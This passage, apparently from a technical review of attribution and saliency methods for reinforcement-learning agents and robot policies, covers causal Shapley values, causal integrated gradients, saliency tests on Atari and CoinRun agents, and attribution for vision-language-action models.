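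They also ran experiments with linear models, in which their preferred values had smaller errors. But they defined the correct score as a feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is its direct effect. The experiments therefore can't show that a user should want the direct effect.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that this approach gives no credit to root causes, such as a genetic marker that acts only through other features. They intervene on the features in the world, so that fixing one feature also changes the features it causes. One of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Janzing and colleagues' approach gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn as for one in winter. For the winter day, causal Shapley values count the season against rentals and the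 unusually mild temperature in favour.

For the downhill car at (1, 5), with both features averaging zero, the causal Shapley value of steepness is 8. Setting steepness before speed raises the expected brake force by 14, setting it after speed raises the force by 2, and the Shapley value is the average of the two. Speed gets the remaining 9 of the total 17. If steepness and speed are correlated only because steep roads have higher speed limits, setting steepness doesn't change speed, so steepness gets 2 and speed gets 15.

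Heskes and colleagues also consider an asymmetric version, which always sets causes before effects and would give steepness 14 and speed 3. They warn that its attributions can change when an arrow with no effect is added to the causal graph. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has an attribution of 0.25. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second changes the asymmetric attributions to 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

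Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between Janzing and colleagues' approach, which is true to the model, and filling in by correlation, which is true to the data, depends on the purpose. In one test, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values using each approach, and replaced up to ten of the highest-ranked features with their averages. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the rankings that were true to the model.

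A biological study may aim to find which features matter in nature. A sparse model can pick one of several correlated features and ignore the rest, and filling in by correlation then recovers more of the relevant ones. Filling in by correlation can also reveal that a model indirectly uses a feature its developers deliberately left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, which still got credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference.

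Both approaches have drawbacks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that filling in features by correlation requires another model of how the features relate, while ignoring the correlations means running the model on unrealistic inputs. Being true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense also doesn't make an explanation causal, because correlations can't distinguish the two versions of the downhill road.

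An attribution that is true to the model is the right choice for finding out what a policy network responds to, or how a faulty sensor would affect it. Predicting how the agent would react to a steeper road requires knowing the causal relations in the world. The loan test shows how easily these two questions get confused. It changed the numbers that the model received, but a real applicant who pays off a debt may change several of those numbers at once.

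### Causal integrated gradients

In October 2026, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, extended integrated gradients (IG) to features that cause one another. As in IG, all features move from a baseline to their actual values. The method then divides each feature's movement into a part that its causes explain and a part of its own. Along the path,

x_i = c_i(causes of x_i) + h_i(α)

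The function c_i predicts the feature from its causes, and h_i is the remainder. When the true functions are unknown, a second model learns them from data. The score of feature i has two terms:

R_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i · ∂x_i/∂α dα + Σ_j ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_j · ∂x_j/∂x_i · dx_i/dα dα

The first term is the direct effect of the feature's own movement, with its causes held fixed. The second adds the feature's effect through each feature j that it directly causes in the causal graph. A longer version of the formula treats chains of several arrows separately. The program still evaluates the model at points on IG's straight line, so the method changes how it assigns credit but doesn't make the inputs on the path more realistic.

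On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 5), the downhill car's speed rises by 5, of which steepness explains 4. Steepness therefore gets 2 directly and 3·4 = 12 through speed, while speed gets 3·1 = 3 for the part that steepness doesn't explain:

| Method | Steepness | Speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Causal Shapley values | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 14 | 3 | 17 |

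The score for steepness equals its total effect, but the score for speed does not. Setting speed alone to zero would lower the brake force by 15, not 3. The two total effects, 14 and 15, add up to more than 17, so no method that satisfies completeness can report both. Michiels and colleagues give an extreme example in which one feature fully determines another and the model uses both equally. Their method gives the determined feature a score of zero. They consider this correct because that feature contributes nothing of its own, but they acknowledge that the method may undervalue features in the middle of a causal chain.

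Like IG, the method satisfies completeness, but it does not satisfy IG's dummy axiom. If the brake force depended only on speed, steepness would still get credit for raising the speed. Michiels and colleagues intend this because the method is meant to find causes further upstream.

They tested it on synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features and known causal relations. The reference for each feature was the change in the model's expected output when do() moves that feature from its baseline to its actual value. They compared only the rankings, because effects don't have to add up as attributions do. For features without causes in the graph, the method's ranking agreed almost perfectly with the reference. Causal Shapley values agreed nearly as well but took much longer to compute, and ordinary IG agreed considerably less. But the models being explained were linear, so the test gives little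 evidence about saturation or about interactions between features inside a network.

They then looked for genes that control other genes. In simulated cells, the method ranked the controlling genes near the top. In real cells exposed to interferon, an immune signal, it again favoured controlling genes, but only 34% to 52% of its ten highest-ranked genes had clearly changed their activity, depending on the cell type, compared with 94% to 100% for ordinary IG. Michiels and colleagues explain that controlling genes rarely change much themselves, so the better ranking depends on whether a biologist wants to find the genes that drive the response or the genes that change during it.

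They didn't test the method on policies. They describe it as true to the data and say it isn't meant for debugging a model's idiosyncratic behaviour. An engineer looking for a fault in the downhill controller would do better with the ordinary scores.

### Wrong and incomplete graphs

Michiels and colleagues also measured how much the method suffers when the graph is wrong. In the simulated cells, they altered the arrows among the controlling genes and checked how well the method still found those genes. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 100 a perfect one, the correct graph gave 97.8:

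| Change to the arrows | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows do the most harm, and added arrows do little. Michiels and colleagues suggest this is because the second model has no relationship to learn along an added arrow. That explanation wouldn't apply to a false arrow between correlated features. If steep roads merely have higher speed limits and a user draws an arrow from steepness to speed, the second model will learn a slope of 4, and steepness will get a score of 14 when its total effect is 2.

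Hidden common causes are therefore a more serious problem, and learning a better model can't solve it. Michiels and colleagues note that the influence of a missing cause ends up in the remainder h_i, and so in the direct score of the feature that the cause affects. When they left out one of a feature's two causes, the indirect scores were typically off by about three quarters of their correct size.

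In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) use IG itself to estimate the graph. They train a network to predict a robot's next state from its current state and action, apply IG to the predictions, and convert the size of each score into the probability of an arrow. They acknowledge that IG was not designed to test causality. Using graphs sampled from these probabilities made the robot's planning more robust to corrupted inputs, which shows that the graphs are useful but not that their arrows are correct.

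Murillo-González and colleagues allow arrows only from one step to the next, because they hold that variables at the same moment can't influence each other. Wang and colleagues need arrows within a step, such as the one from distance travelled to distance remaining. Part of the disagreement comes from the length of a step. If the downhill controller acts every few milliseconds, a steeper road raises the brake force by 2 immediately and by another 12 over later steps as the car gains speed. If it acts once a minute, the brake force may rise by the full 14 in a single action. In a simulator, a user can make the road steeper and let the simulation work out the speed, without having to settle this by drawing a graph.

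## What happened when saliency claims about game-playing agents were tested?

Video games are useful for testing saliency maps because researchers can edit the game and see how the agent responds. Some tests used gradient maps and others used perturbation maps, and a result for one kind may not hold for the other.

### Blurred patches and planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues turned to perturbation because they found the gradient maps of Atari agents hard to interpret. They accepted that a gradient has a clear mathematical meaning and takes little compute, but objected that changing an image along the gradient tends to make it less realistic. The change to the image that raises an action's logit fastest may look like noise rather than a ball in a different place.

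Their method blurs one small patch of the current frame at a time, which makes the position of anything in that patch less certain. With M as a soft round mask centred on the patch, the altered frame is

x' = (1 − M)·x + M·blur(x)

and the patch's score is half the squared change in the logits:

score = ½ Σ_a (z_a(x) − z_a(x'))²

The frames are 80 by 80 pixels, so placing a patch at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame.

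The score is never negative, so it can't show whether a patch counts for or against an action. It can also be positive when blurring the patch doesn't affect behaviour. For example, with four actions, a blur that adds 1 to every logit gives the patch a score of 2.

Greydanus and colleagues checked the maps by planting a feature they knew would matter. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added hint pixels at the top of every frame. The hints encoded the expert's most probable action for some agents and were random for the control agents. After training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the two groups' maps differed clearly in all three games.

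The maps also helped people who weren't experts. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 35.5% said the control agent had the more robust strategy. After they watched the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did.

This is good evidence that blur maps can reveal a feature that dominates a policy, but weaker evidence for detailed interpretations of the maps. In Pong, the maps showed almost no saliency on the ball as it approached the agent's paddle, and the researchers suggested that the agent was exploiting a precise series of moves that beats this particular opponent. But the researchers blurred only the current frame, and their agents have a memory, so the ball's earlier path could still have influenced the action. Changing the opponent or moving the ball mid-rally would have tested the suggestion.

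### Forty-six claims, three with further evidence

Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers use saliency maps. They started with 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 treat the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also use them to explain its behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. The largest group, 21 claims, relies on gradient maps, and none of those claims had such evidence.

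Some claims are hard to test. One is that an agent playing Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it isn't clear what observation could show that mistake. By contrast, researchers tested their suspicion that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route by putting an extra pellet beside the route. The agent behaved as it had in training and left the pellet uneaten.

Atrey and colleagues recommend that every saliency claim state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results from it. A researcher can then change the objects and check whether the agent behaves as the claim predicts.

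They distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters the pixels but not the game's hidden state, as blurring does.
- A semantics-preserving intervention alters the state but keeps the concept of interest, for example by mirroring the whole scene.
- A "fat-hand" intervention also alters things that the researcher meant to leave alone, as when moving the player to a new position changes its distance from everything else.

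Most saliency methods rely on distortions, while most of the claims are about objects in the game.

### Moving the bricks, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims they had formed by watching saliency maps of trained agents. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly.

In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and good players open a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The tunnel was bright in the saliency maps, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be about as bright. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient to the left and more salient to the right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, which leaves their relative positions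 the same. These results are evidence against a general ability to aim at tunnels, although the agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in one particular place.

The next test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using the score to navigate the board. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways, with 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of play. The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, but the brightness of the score on the map hardly changed.

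They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. They did this for gradient maps, for blur maps and for object masking, which paints over an object with the background colour:

| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
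| One number for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The p-values published by Atrey and colleagues show that only one of the object-masking correlations, 0.041, is insignificant, although their text says that all but one are. The p-values are also doubtful, because they are consistent with 1,000 independent measurements, and successive steps of a game are not independent. The size of the correlations is more informative. For gradient maps, the change in saliency accounts for only 7% to 8% of the variation in the change in reward.

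Even that may be partly an artefact. When an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to zero and carried its last reward forward, so both moved away from their values in the original game at the same time.

The last test concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player. If so, the agent might have learned to recognise and avoid nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, gradient saliency was only slightly higher for closer enemies, with correlations between saliency and distance of −0.055 to −0.145. The correlations were stronger for blur maps, at −0.19 to −0.32.

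The researchers then moved the enemies closer or further away. For object masking, the correlations between distance and saliency were all between −0.063 and 0.039. For blur maps, one of the five enemies showed a weak effect in the expected direction. For gradients, the slope, correlation and p-value were all exactly zero for every enemy. These zeros should be treated with caution because a slope of zero normally comes with a high p-value. They may come from an error in the calculation or from saliency that never changed.

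Gradient results are available only for the two Amidar tests, and none of the tests covered integrated gradients (IG).

### What the tests refute

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't be relied on to show causal relationships between game concepts and an agent's behaviour. Their results support that conclusion, but they don't show that the gradients mismeasured how sensitive the agent's output was to the pixels.

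In the Amidar score test, the saliency maps correctly highlighted the displayed score as an input that mattered, since changing it harmed the agent's play. The brightness did not predict how much harm each change would do, but a gradient needn't predict that. For example, the braking policy at (0.17, 0.5) has a logit gradient of (12, 2) and a 0.510 probability of braking. Stopping the car lowers the probability to 0.277 but leaves the gradient at (12, 2). A test for a change in saliency to match the change in behaviour would find none, although the gradient is correct both before and after the car stops.

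The agent may have played poorly because it used the score as a guide, as hypothesized, or because unfamiliar numbers disrupted the network.

Because of saturation, an agent can respond most strongly to the nearest enemies and still have low gradients for them, just as the braking policy's gradient for proximity drops to zero once an obstacle is close enough. So finding no relationship between distance and saliency doesn't show that the agent fails to avoid nearby enemies. Testing that would require moving an enemy and recording the agent's action, but this experiment recorded only saliency.

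Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, also object that when a hypothesis fails, the experiment can't show whether the map misrepresented the network or a person misread an accurate map. Forming and checking the hypotheses also takes a lot of human effort. The paper therefore uses automatic tests of the maps themselves.

### Scrambling the network

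*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, describes two tests based on the idea that a map that explains a network should change if the network does. The parameter randomisation test compares maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one of the same design. The data randomisation test compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

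Some widely used methods gave maps that depended on neither the network's weights nor its training data. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM among them. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using the network. An outline of a dog looks like a convincing explanation of the answer "dog", regardless of what the network computed.

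This matters for agents because Rosynski and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation gave the most stable maps of Breakout and Seaquest. But the evidence against that method isn't conclusive. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld show in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the results of parameter randomisation depend on the images. They built tasks in which each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. On these tasks, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights. A game screen also contains several objects, so it is probably more like these images than like a photograph of one dog.

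Passing such a test is a minimum requirement. Plain gradients would pass because scrambling the braking policy's coefficients would change them, yet they still give proximity a score of zero at (0.9, 0.5).

Huber and colleagues applied parameter randomisation to deep Q-networks trained on four Atari games. They tested five perturbation methods and no gradient methods. They randomised one layer after another, starting with the output layer, and measured how similar the saliency maps remained to the originals, using 1,000 states from each game. Most of the maps changed considerably. The exception that concerned them most was the method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer has the most direct influence on the agent's choice.

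To find the cause, they changed one part of the method at a time. Painting the patches black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring each patch by its effect on the chosen action instead of on all actions made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

The formula suggests why. Suppose blurring a patch changes the activations of the last hidden layer by Δh, and the output layer multiplies them by a matrix W. The patch's score is then ½‖WΔh‖². If W consists of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are n actions, the average score is

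½ · n · σ² · ‖Δh‖²

Apart from the scale, this depends only on how much the hidden layer changed, so summing over all the actions discards much of the information about which action the patch favours.

### Uncovering the screen pixel by pixel

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring pixels influence the agent's output. They started from an all-black frame or one of random noise and restored the real pixels from highest score to lowest, about 1.2% of the frame at a time. If a saliency map ranks the pixels well, the output should rise quickly. They ran the test for the chosen action's Q-value and for its advantage, estimated as that Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions.

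No method did well on every version of the test. Painting over patches worked best for Q-values. For advantages, the best method was SARFA, which measures how a perturbation affects the chosen action relative to the others. In Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps examined highlighted the displayed score, while all the other methods often did. The score helps predict future reward, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

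The results also depended heavily on how the researchers covered the pixels. Methods that painted patches black did well when the test started from a black frame and poorly when it started from noise. Methods that used grey or blurred patches showed the reverse pattern. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, randomly generated maps beat all the methods in the main comparison when the test started from noise and measured advantages. The methods lost even though the researchers had searched 4,918 combinations of settings for ones that did well on this same kind of test.

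Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers can use each of these methods to answer a narrow question, such as which objects' presence affected the choice of action, but not the general question of which region mattered most for a decision.

### Predicting the action from the map

If an attribution explains an agent's choice, it should be possible to infer the action from it. Chen and colleagues used this idea to build a test that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting a heatmap. They label each feature with the action for which it scores highest, then combine the labels in a vote that gives nearby features more weight because the agent can reach them sooner. The agreement score is the share of frames in which the winning action is the one the agent took.

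They compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and IG with two perturbation methods, SARFA and occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time with a blank. In one version of Pac-Man, the agent received a grid that marked the position of every object with a 1. In the other games, it received images. These are the scores when each vote's weight falls off smoothly with distance:

| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
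|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, grid | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Pac-Man, images | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Space Invaders | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Breakout | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

On the grid, picking one of the four moves at random would give 0.25, so the three gradient-based methods did barely better than guessing. The gap is much smaller for images. When the researchers instead counted all features within a fixed distance equally and ignored the rest, plain gradients had the best score for Space Invaders, 0.38 against 0.34 for occlusion. But they chose the cut-off distance that gave the highest agreement, so these scores are somewhat inflated.

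The grid result makes sense given the inputs. A pellet is either there or not, and occlusion changes its entry from 1 to 0, as happens when the agent eats it. A gradient describes what would happen if the pellet became very slightly less present. IG used a grid with no walls, pellets or agent as its baseline, and Chen and colleagues blame such meaningless inputs for part of the poor results.

However, agreement depends on the voting rule as well as the attribution. The Pac-Man scores use only the pellets' votes, so if the agent turns away from a pellet to escape a ghost, an accurate attribution for that pellet will predict the wrong move.

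The same work includes a simpler intervention in Pac-Man, where attribution maps sometimes gave high scores to objects far from the agent. Using 6,000 states, the researchers altered all the objects at a given distance at once and found that altering distant ones rarely changed the agent's move. This gives good reason to doubt that those objects were important for the choice, although they could still have shifted the Q-values without changing which was highest.

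### Editing a CoinRun agent

The strongest evidence in favour of attribution comes from a project that used it to find hidden features in an agent's network and then edited the network. The agent played CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and pits to reach a coin. Collecting the coin earns the only reward, so the agent's value estimate is roughly its estimated chance of completing the level.

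The researchers applied IG to the value estimate, but scored the activations of a hidden layer instead of the pixels. They used a baseline of all-zero activations and ten points on the path. They then grouped the scores into a few directions in the space of activations, some of which matched recognisable objects, such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. Each direction also had a location on the screen, so the researchers could show where features were scored as raising or lowering the value estimate.

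These displays helped explain odd changes in the estimated chance of success. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network treated a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network treated the crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

To test the directions, the researchers removed one at a time. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, multiplying the next layer's weights by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² makes that layer ignore v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. They then let each edited agent play 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures:

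| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw direction | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. Removing the other direction mainly increased failures involving left-moving enemies. Failures involving right-moving enemies also rose, possibly because enemies can turn round.

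This is a causal test in closed loop. The attribution identified a part of the network, and editing that part changed the agent's behaviour in the expected way. When buzzsaws were made invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.2% of levels. The edit therefore produced only about two fifths of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the attribution missed.

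The edits tested the directions but not the individual attribution scores, some of which were puzzling. In one frame, the buzzsaw direction had a positive score at one position and a negative score next to it. The researchers suspected that correlated features caused this. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, and the end always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both options give the same estimate in every ordinary level but different attributions.

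### The coin that the agent ignored

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level. Another research group moved it to random places and tested agents that had trained on the ordinary game. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agent from the editing project did the same, although its maps had shown the coin contributing positively to the value estimate.

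The two findings are compatible. The maps explained the value estimate, not the choice of action, and in ordinary levels seeing a coin predicts success. The maps also came from levels where the coin and the final wall appeared together, so they couldn't show which one the agent would pursue if they were apart. The impossibility theorem gives a general reason not to expect IG to answer such a question.

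When the second group computed attributions in the altered levels, the coin generally no longer had a positive score. They also plotted the value estimate over one level, and it rose much more when the agent was about to reach the far wall than when it was near the coin.

The lead researcher of the editing project agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out problems with the new attributions. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun that lacks the grey squares showing the agent's speed in the corner of the screen, so the images were less like the network's training images than the group had realised. The group had also used the same altered levels to find the important directions and to measure them. The coin direction might still have had some influence, but too little for the procedure to select it.

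Finding the directions in ordinary levels and then measuring their scores in the altered ones would be a fairer comparison. Even then, the coin's score could be lower because the early layers respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or because the later layers give the same response less weight. Measuring the activations separately from the gradients would help to distinguish these causes.

### Saliency as a measurement across training

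Beylier and colleagues add up the saliency on each object and average it over a fixed set of 50 observations, rather than explaining single frames. They repeat this measurement throughout training. Since the observations stay the same, any change in an object's share of the saliency must come from changes in the network's weights. They then test their findings by changing the game. They compute saliency mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution, and repeat key measurements with gradients, SmoothGrad and blur maps.

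An experiment in Breakout compared four learning algorithms, with ten agents each. By the end of training, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the saliency in two types of Q-network, DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20% in A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. When the colour of the bricks was changed, the Q-networks lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

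Nobody would have spotted this weakness from the agents' ordinary scores, because QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO. The gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps also showed the Q-networks' reliance on bricks. But SmoothGrad exaggerated the bricks' share of the saliency in the other agents, perhaps because its noise spread saliency from neighbouring objects.

The difference seems to come partly from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that Q-networks reuse during training. In DQN agents, a larger buffer raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60% and made the agents more vulnerable to the colour change. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and these results come from only three agents per setting.

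A custom version of Pong with two balls gave a similar match between saliency and behaviour. The researchers varied which of the balls earned rewards. In trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one with the larger share of saliency. Agents trained with a second ball that earned nothing still had some saliency on that ball and sometimes played it. Swapping the colours of the balls didn't change the pattern.

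The results were less clear for the simulated arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a screen. When the buttons stayed in place, the agent could rely on its sense of the arm's position, and the buttons had little saliency. Relevance propagation assigned significantly more saliency to the buttons in agents trained with moving buttons. The gradient maps differed in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

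These comparisons avoid some of the problems with single heatmaps, because a bias that affects all the agents equally can't explain a difference between them. They are less reliable when the objects differ. In Pong, doubling the size of the ball substantially raised the ball's share before the agent had learned anything. Because the gradient maps explain the last hidden layer, not the action, a high share for the bricks could also reflect information that doesn't affect the agent's choices. The colour change ruled out this possibility for the Breakout agents.

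## How are attributions computed and checked for robot policies built on language models?

Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn an instruction in words, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements. They are built on large networks already trained on text and images. Their outputs are more complicated than an Atari agent's choice of a button, so it is harder to choose which number to differentiate.

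The network cuts each camera image into patches and converts each patch and each piece of the instruction into a token, which is a list of numbers. It also receives the positions of the robot's joints and gripper as numbers. Adding the attribution scores of a token's numbers gives one score for that patch or piece of the instruction. The network usually outputs several actions at once, called a chunk. For example, the robot-arm policy Evo-1 outputs 50 actions at a time, and in one standard set-up the robot carries out the first 15 before the cameras take new images.

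### Action tokens and flow matching

Some policies write their actions as tokens, in the same way as a language model writes words. The log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

log π(y₁, …, y_n | x) = Σ_j log p(y_j | x, y₁, …, y_{j−1})

Backpropagating this sum gives one map for the whole sequence. The least certain choices dominate the map, as they do when log-probabilities are summed over a trajectory. Suppose a policy chooses one token with probability 0.99 and the next with probability 0.6, each from two options, and the logits are equally sensitive to the input. The second token then contributes 40 times as much to the map as the first. If the model also writes out its reasoning, the sum has to exclude those words, or the map will partly explain the wording of the reasoning.

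When every action is a single token, attributions can be computed from that token's logit alone. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* for a maze planner that sees only the first image and tracks its progress in an internal state. They describe their attribution maps as showing local sensitivity with that state held fixed.

A flow-matching policy generates a motion from random noise instead of choosing from a list of actions. In training, the program mixes noise u₀ with a demonstrated motion u₁, u_t = (1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁, and the network v learns to predict the difference u₁ − u₀ from the mixture and the observation. To act, the program starts from fresh noise and repeatedly adds a small fraction of the predicted difference.

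The probability density of the finished motion depends on how much these steps stretch or squeeze the space of possible motions:

log p(u₁|x) = log p(u₀) − ∫₀¹ trace(∂v/∂u_t) dt

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that the trace makes exact likelihoods computationally demanding or intractable, and *πRL* (2025) adds that they are inaccurate when the policy uses only a few denoising steps. An attribution would also need the derivative of the trace with respect to the image, which is a second derivative of the network. Fixing the starting noise is easier. The finished motion is then an ordinary function of the observation, and one can differentiate any part of it, such as how far the gripper moves left.

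Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, instead chose the sum of the squared outputs f of Evo-1's action decoder over all 32 of its steps:

φ = Σ_t ‖f(u_t, x, t)‖²

This needs only one backward pass and covers every part of the motion, but φ measures the size of the outputs, not which action they produce. Suppose the output is a movement of length 1, (cos θ, sin θ), whose direction θ depends only on the position of a cup. Then φ is always 1 and its gradient is zero, even though the cup's position determines where the hand goes. The method also treats the half-finished motion u_t as fixed at each step, so it captures a patch's direct effect on each step but leaves out its effect on later steps through earlier ones.

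GRAF-VLA uses the transformer's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token, instead of carrying the gradient back to the pixels. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of φ with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and combines the results over the network's layers and the 32 steps. For the robot's joints and gripper, it uses gradient times input.

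### Masking and insertion while the robot acts

Agrawal and colleagues tested the maps by masking, which blanks out the highest-scoring patches, and by insertion, which keeps only those patches. At every new image, the program ranked the patches again, altered the input and let the simulated robot act on the result. If the ranking is good, the robot's success rate is low under masking and high under insertion.

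They compared GRAF-VLA with random patches and with AGVP, a method that scores patches by raw attention without gradients. AGVP's original purpose is to discard unneeded patches inside a robot policy. The researchers ran one version that uses only early layers and one that uses all layers. These are the success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects:

| Test on LIBERO | GRAF-VLA | AGVP, early layers | AGVP, all layers | Random |
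|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 10% of patches | 59.5% | 41.5% | 54.2% | 84.5% |
| Mask 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 12.8% | 80.5% |
| Mask 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 52.5% |
| Keep only 30% | 37.0% | 56.0% | 17.0% | 4.8% |
| Keep only 50% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 60.8% | 57.2% |
| Keep only 70% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 78.2% | 80.0% |

Both methods find patches the policy needs. But the early-layer version of AGVP did better than GRAF-VLA in tests that masked or kept only a few patches, where the ranking matters most. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's two cameras might let the policy make up for patches missing from one view.

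On Meta-World, a set of 50 simpler simulated tasks, GRAF-VLA was well ahead. Masking its top 10% of patches cut success to 18.8%, compared with 35.4% for AGVP's early-layer version, and keeping only its top 30% gave 47.8% success, compared with 22.8%. However, the researchers tuned GRAF-VLA's settings on closed-loop success in both benchmarks, using different random seeds from the final test, and left AGVP at its published settings. This tuning may explain some of GRAF-VLA's lead on Meta-World.

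Blanked patches may also disrupt a policy because they are unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem for a language model trained to fill in masked words, because that model learned to treat a mask token as missing information. Ordinary language models don't learn such a token. In the random control for Evo-1 on LIBERO, blanking a random 30% of patches still left a success rate of 80.5%, so unfamiliar patches alone can't explain the drop to 5.2%.

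The maps sometimes highlighted empty corners of the image. Agrawal and colleagues point to a known behavior of image transformers, which store information about the whole scene in the tokens of uninformative patches. If that is the cause, the policy relies on the corner's token rather than its pixels, and blanking those pixels should have little effect, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Three methods on navigation models

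*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) compares integrated gradients (IG), token activation maps and an intervention method on four policies that write tokens. These models guide a robot through a building by following instructions such as "walk towards the stairs". They choose among moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping.

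*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the intervention method, called the Interventional Significance Score (ISS). It blurs random sets of image patches, reruns the policy and measures how much the action changes. A patch's score is the average change over the runs in which it was blurred. With 100 random sets, this took 5.18 seconds for a robot-arm policy that normally takes 0.079 seconds to plan. Makowski and colleagues measured the change in the position and heading that the planned moves would lead to.

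IG was computed for the mean log-probability of the output tokens, along a path from corrupted inputs to the real ones. Using the mean instead of the sum doesn't change how patches rank within one decision, but it changes the relative scale of attributions for outputs of different lengths. Token activation maps measure how closely the network's internal representation of each patch matches the word being generated, after removing the part of the match due to earlier words. They use neither gradients nor interventions.

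People marked the image regions that mattered for the next move at 200 decision points. The researchers then calculated what share of each map's highest-scoring pixels lay in the marked regions:

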